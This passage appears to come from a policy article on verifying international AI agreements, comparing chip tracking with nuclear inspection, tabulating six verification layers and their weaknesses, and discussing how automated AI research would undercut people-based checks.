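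AI inspectors would have an advantage over nuclear inspectors if they could track every new chip from the factory. They would need to search for hidden chips mainly at the start of an agreement, because the hidden stock could not grow afterward. A secret enrichment plant, by contrast, can keep producing more uranium. But if algorithms keep improving, hidden chips could remain dangerous even as better models appear elsewhere, because the same chips can train more capable models every year until they wear out.

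### Back to people

Counting chips thus cannot find small hidden clusters, and it does nothing about research that makes small clusters more useful. Most of the detailed proposals rely on people to fill these gaps. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, five include protection for whistleblowers, four include interviews or human intelligence, and two would monitor where researchers work.

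*Verifying International Agreements on AI* has the fullest plan. It describes six layers of verification, half of which rely on people:

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip logs its own activity for confidential analysis | Inspectors may not trust the supplier, and some chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted intercept data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
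| Sensors | Power meters and similar devices test whether declared work accounts for all the computing | Unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations through a protected channel | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Depends on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepts and hacking | Outsiders cannot easily check the findings |

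Baker and colleagues designed the layers to be largely independent, so that a government would have to defeat all of them to cheat safely. They expect the three technical layers to remain open to evasion until engineers make substantial progress. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, which rates 20 hardware mechanisms, similarly finds that those a treaty would need most are the least developed. It recommends equipment that reveals tampering, as IAEA seals do, rather than equipment that makes tampering impossible. The three layers that rely on people need little new technology and could start first.

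Interviews in Iraq helped nuclear inspectors most when they had documents and samples to compare with the answers. AI inspectors could similarly check a tip about a hidden data centre by visiting the building and counting the chips. A tip about an algorithm would be much harder to check, because the algorithm might exist only in a few people's heads and a short computer program. Small clusters, which satellites can miss, also have fewer employees who might report them and leave fewer records.

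Monitoring researchers would address algorithms more directly than monitoring compute. Barnett describes governments tracking researchers and regularly interviewing them about their work. Relatively few people can advance the leading models, so recruiting several of them for a secret programme might attract attention. But researchers could move to a country that refused to take part, and a government that kept inspectors out of its military data centres would probably keep them away from its classified research staff too.

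The American board of 1946 expected nuclear inspectors to need a similar system, but fissile material was a better thing to track. Chips are less useful for this purpose, and become less so as algorithms improve, so an AI agreement meant to last would probably have to rely on tracking people more than the IAEA does. The workforce, which is mostly in private companies, would raise the same objections that kept nuclear safeguards from tracking people.

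Watching researchers helps only while people do the research, and AI systems are taking over some of it. Epoch AI tracks one sign of this shift, the share of working days on which contributors to OpenAI's programming tool Codex completed work that would normally take very high effort. That share rose from about 2 per cent in the second quarter of 2025 to about 8 per cent a year later. Barnett argues that restrictions aimed at human researchers would be far less effective if AI systems could automate AI research. A government could then run AI systems on its own chips instead of recruiting a secret team, and inspectors would have no former team members to interview.

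Inspectors would then have to go back to monitoring chips, but their job would be harder than counting training runs because they would need to know what finished models were doing, even on small clusters. How much inspectors could still achieve depends on whether most improvements in algorithms help only in large training runs, which is unresolved. If they do, automated researchers would still need big data centres to make rapid progress, and inspectors could look for those. If the improvements work just as well on a small scale, a few unregistered chips could run a model that keeps lowering the compute its successors need, and inspectors would have no researcher to question and no building to find by satellite.
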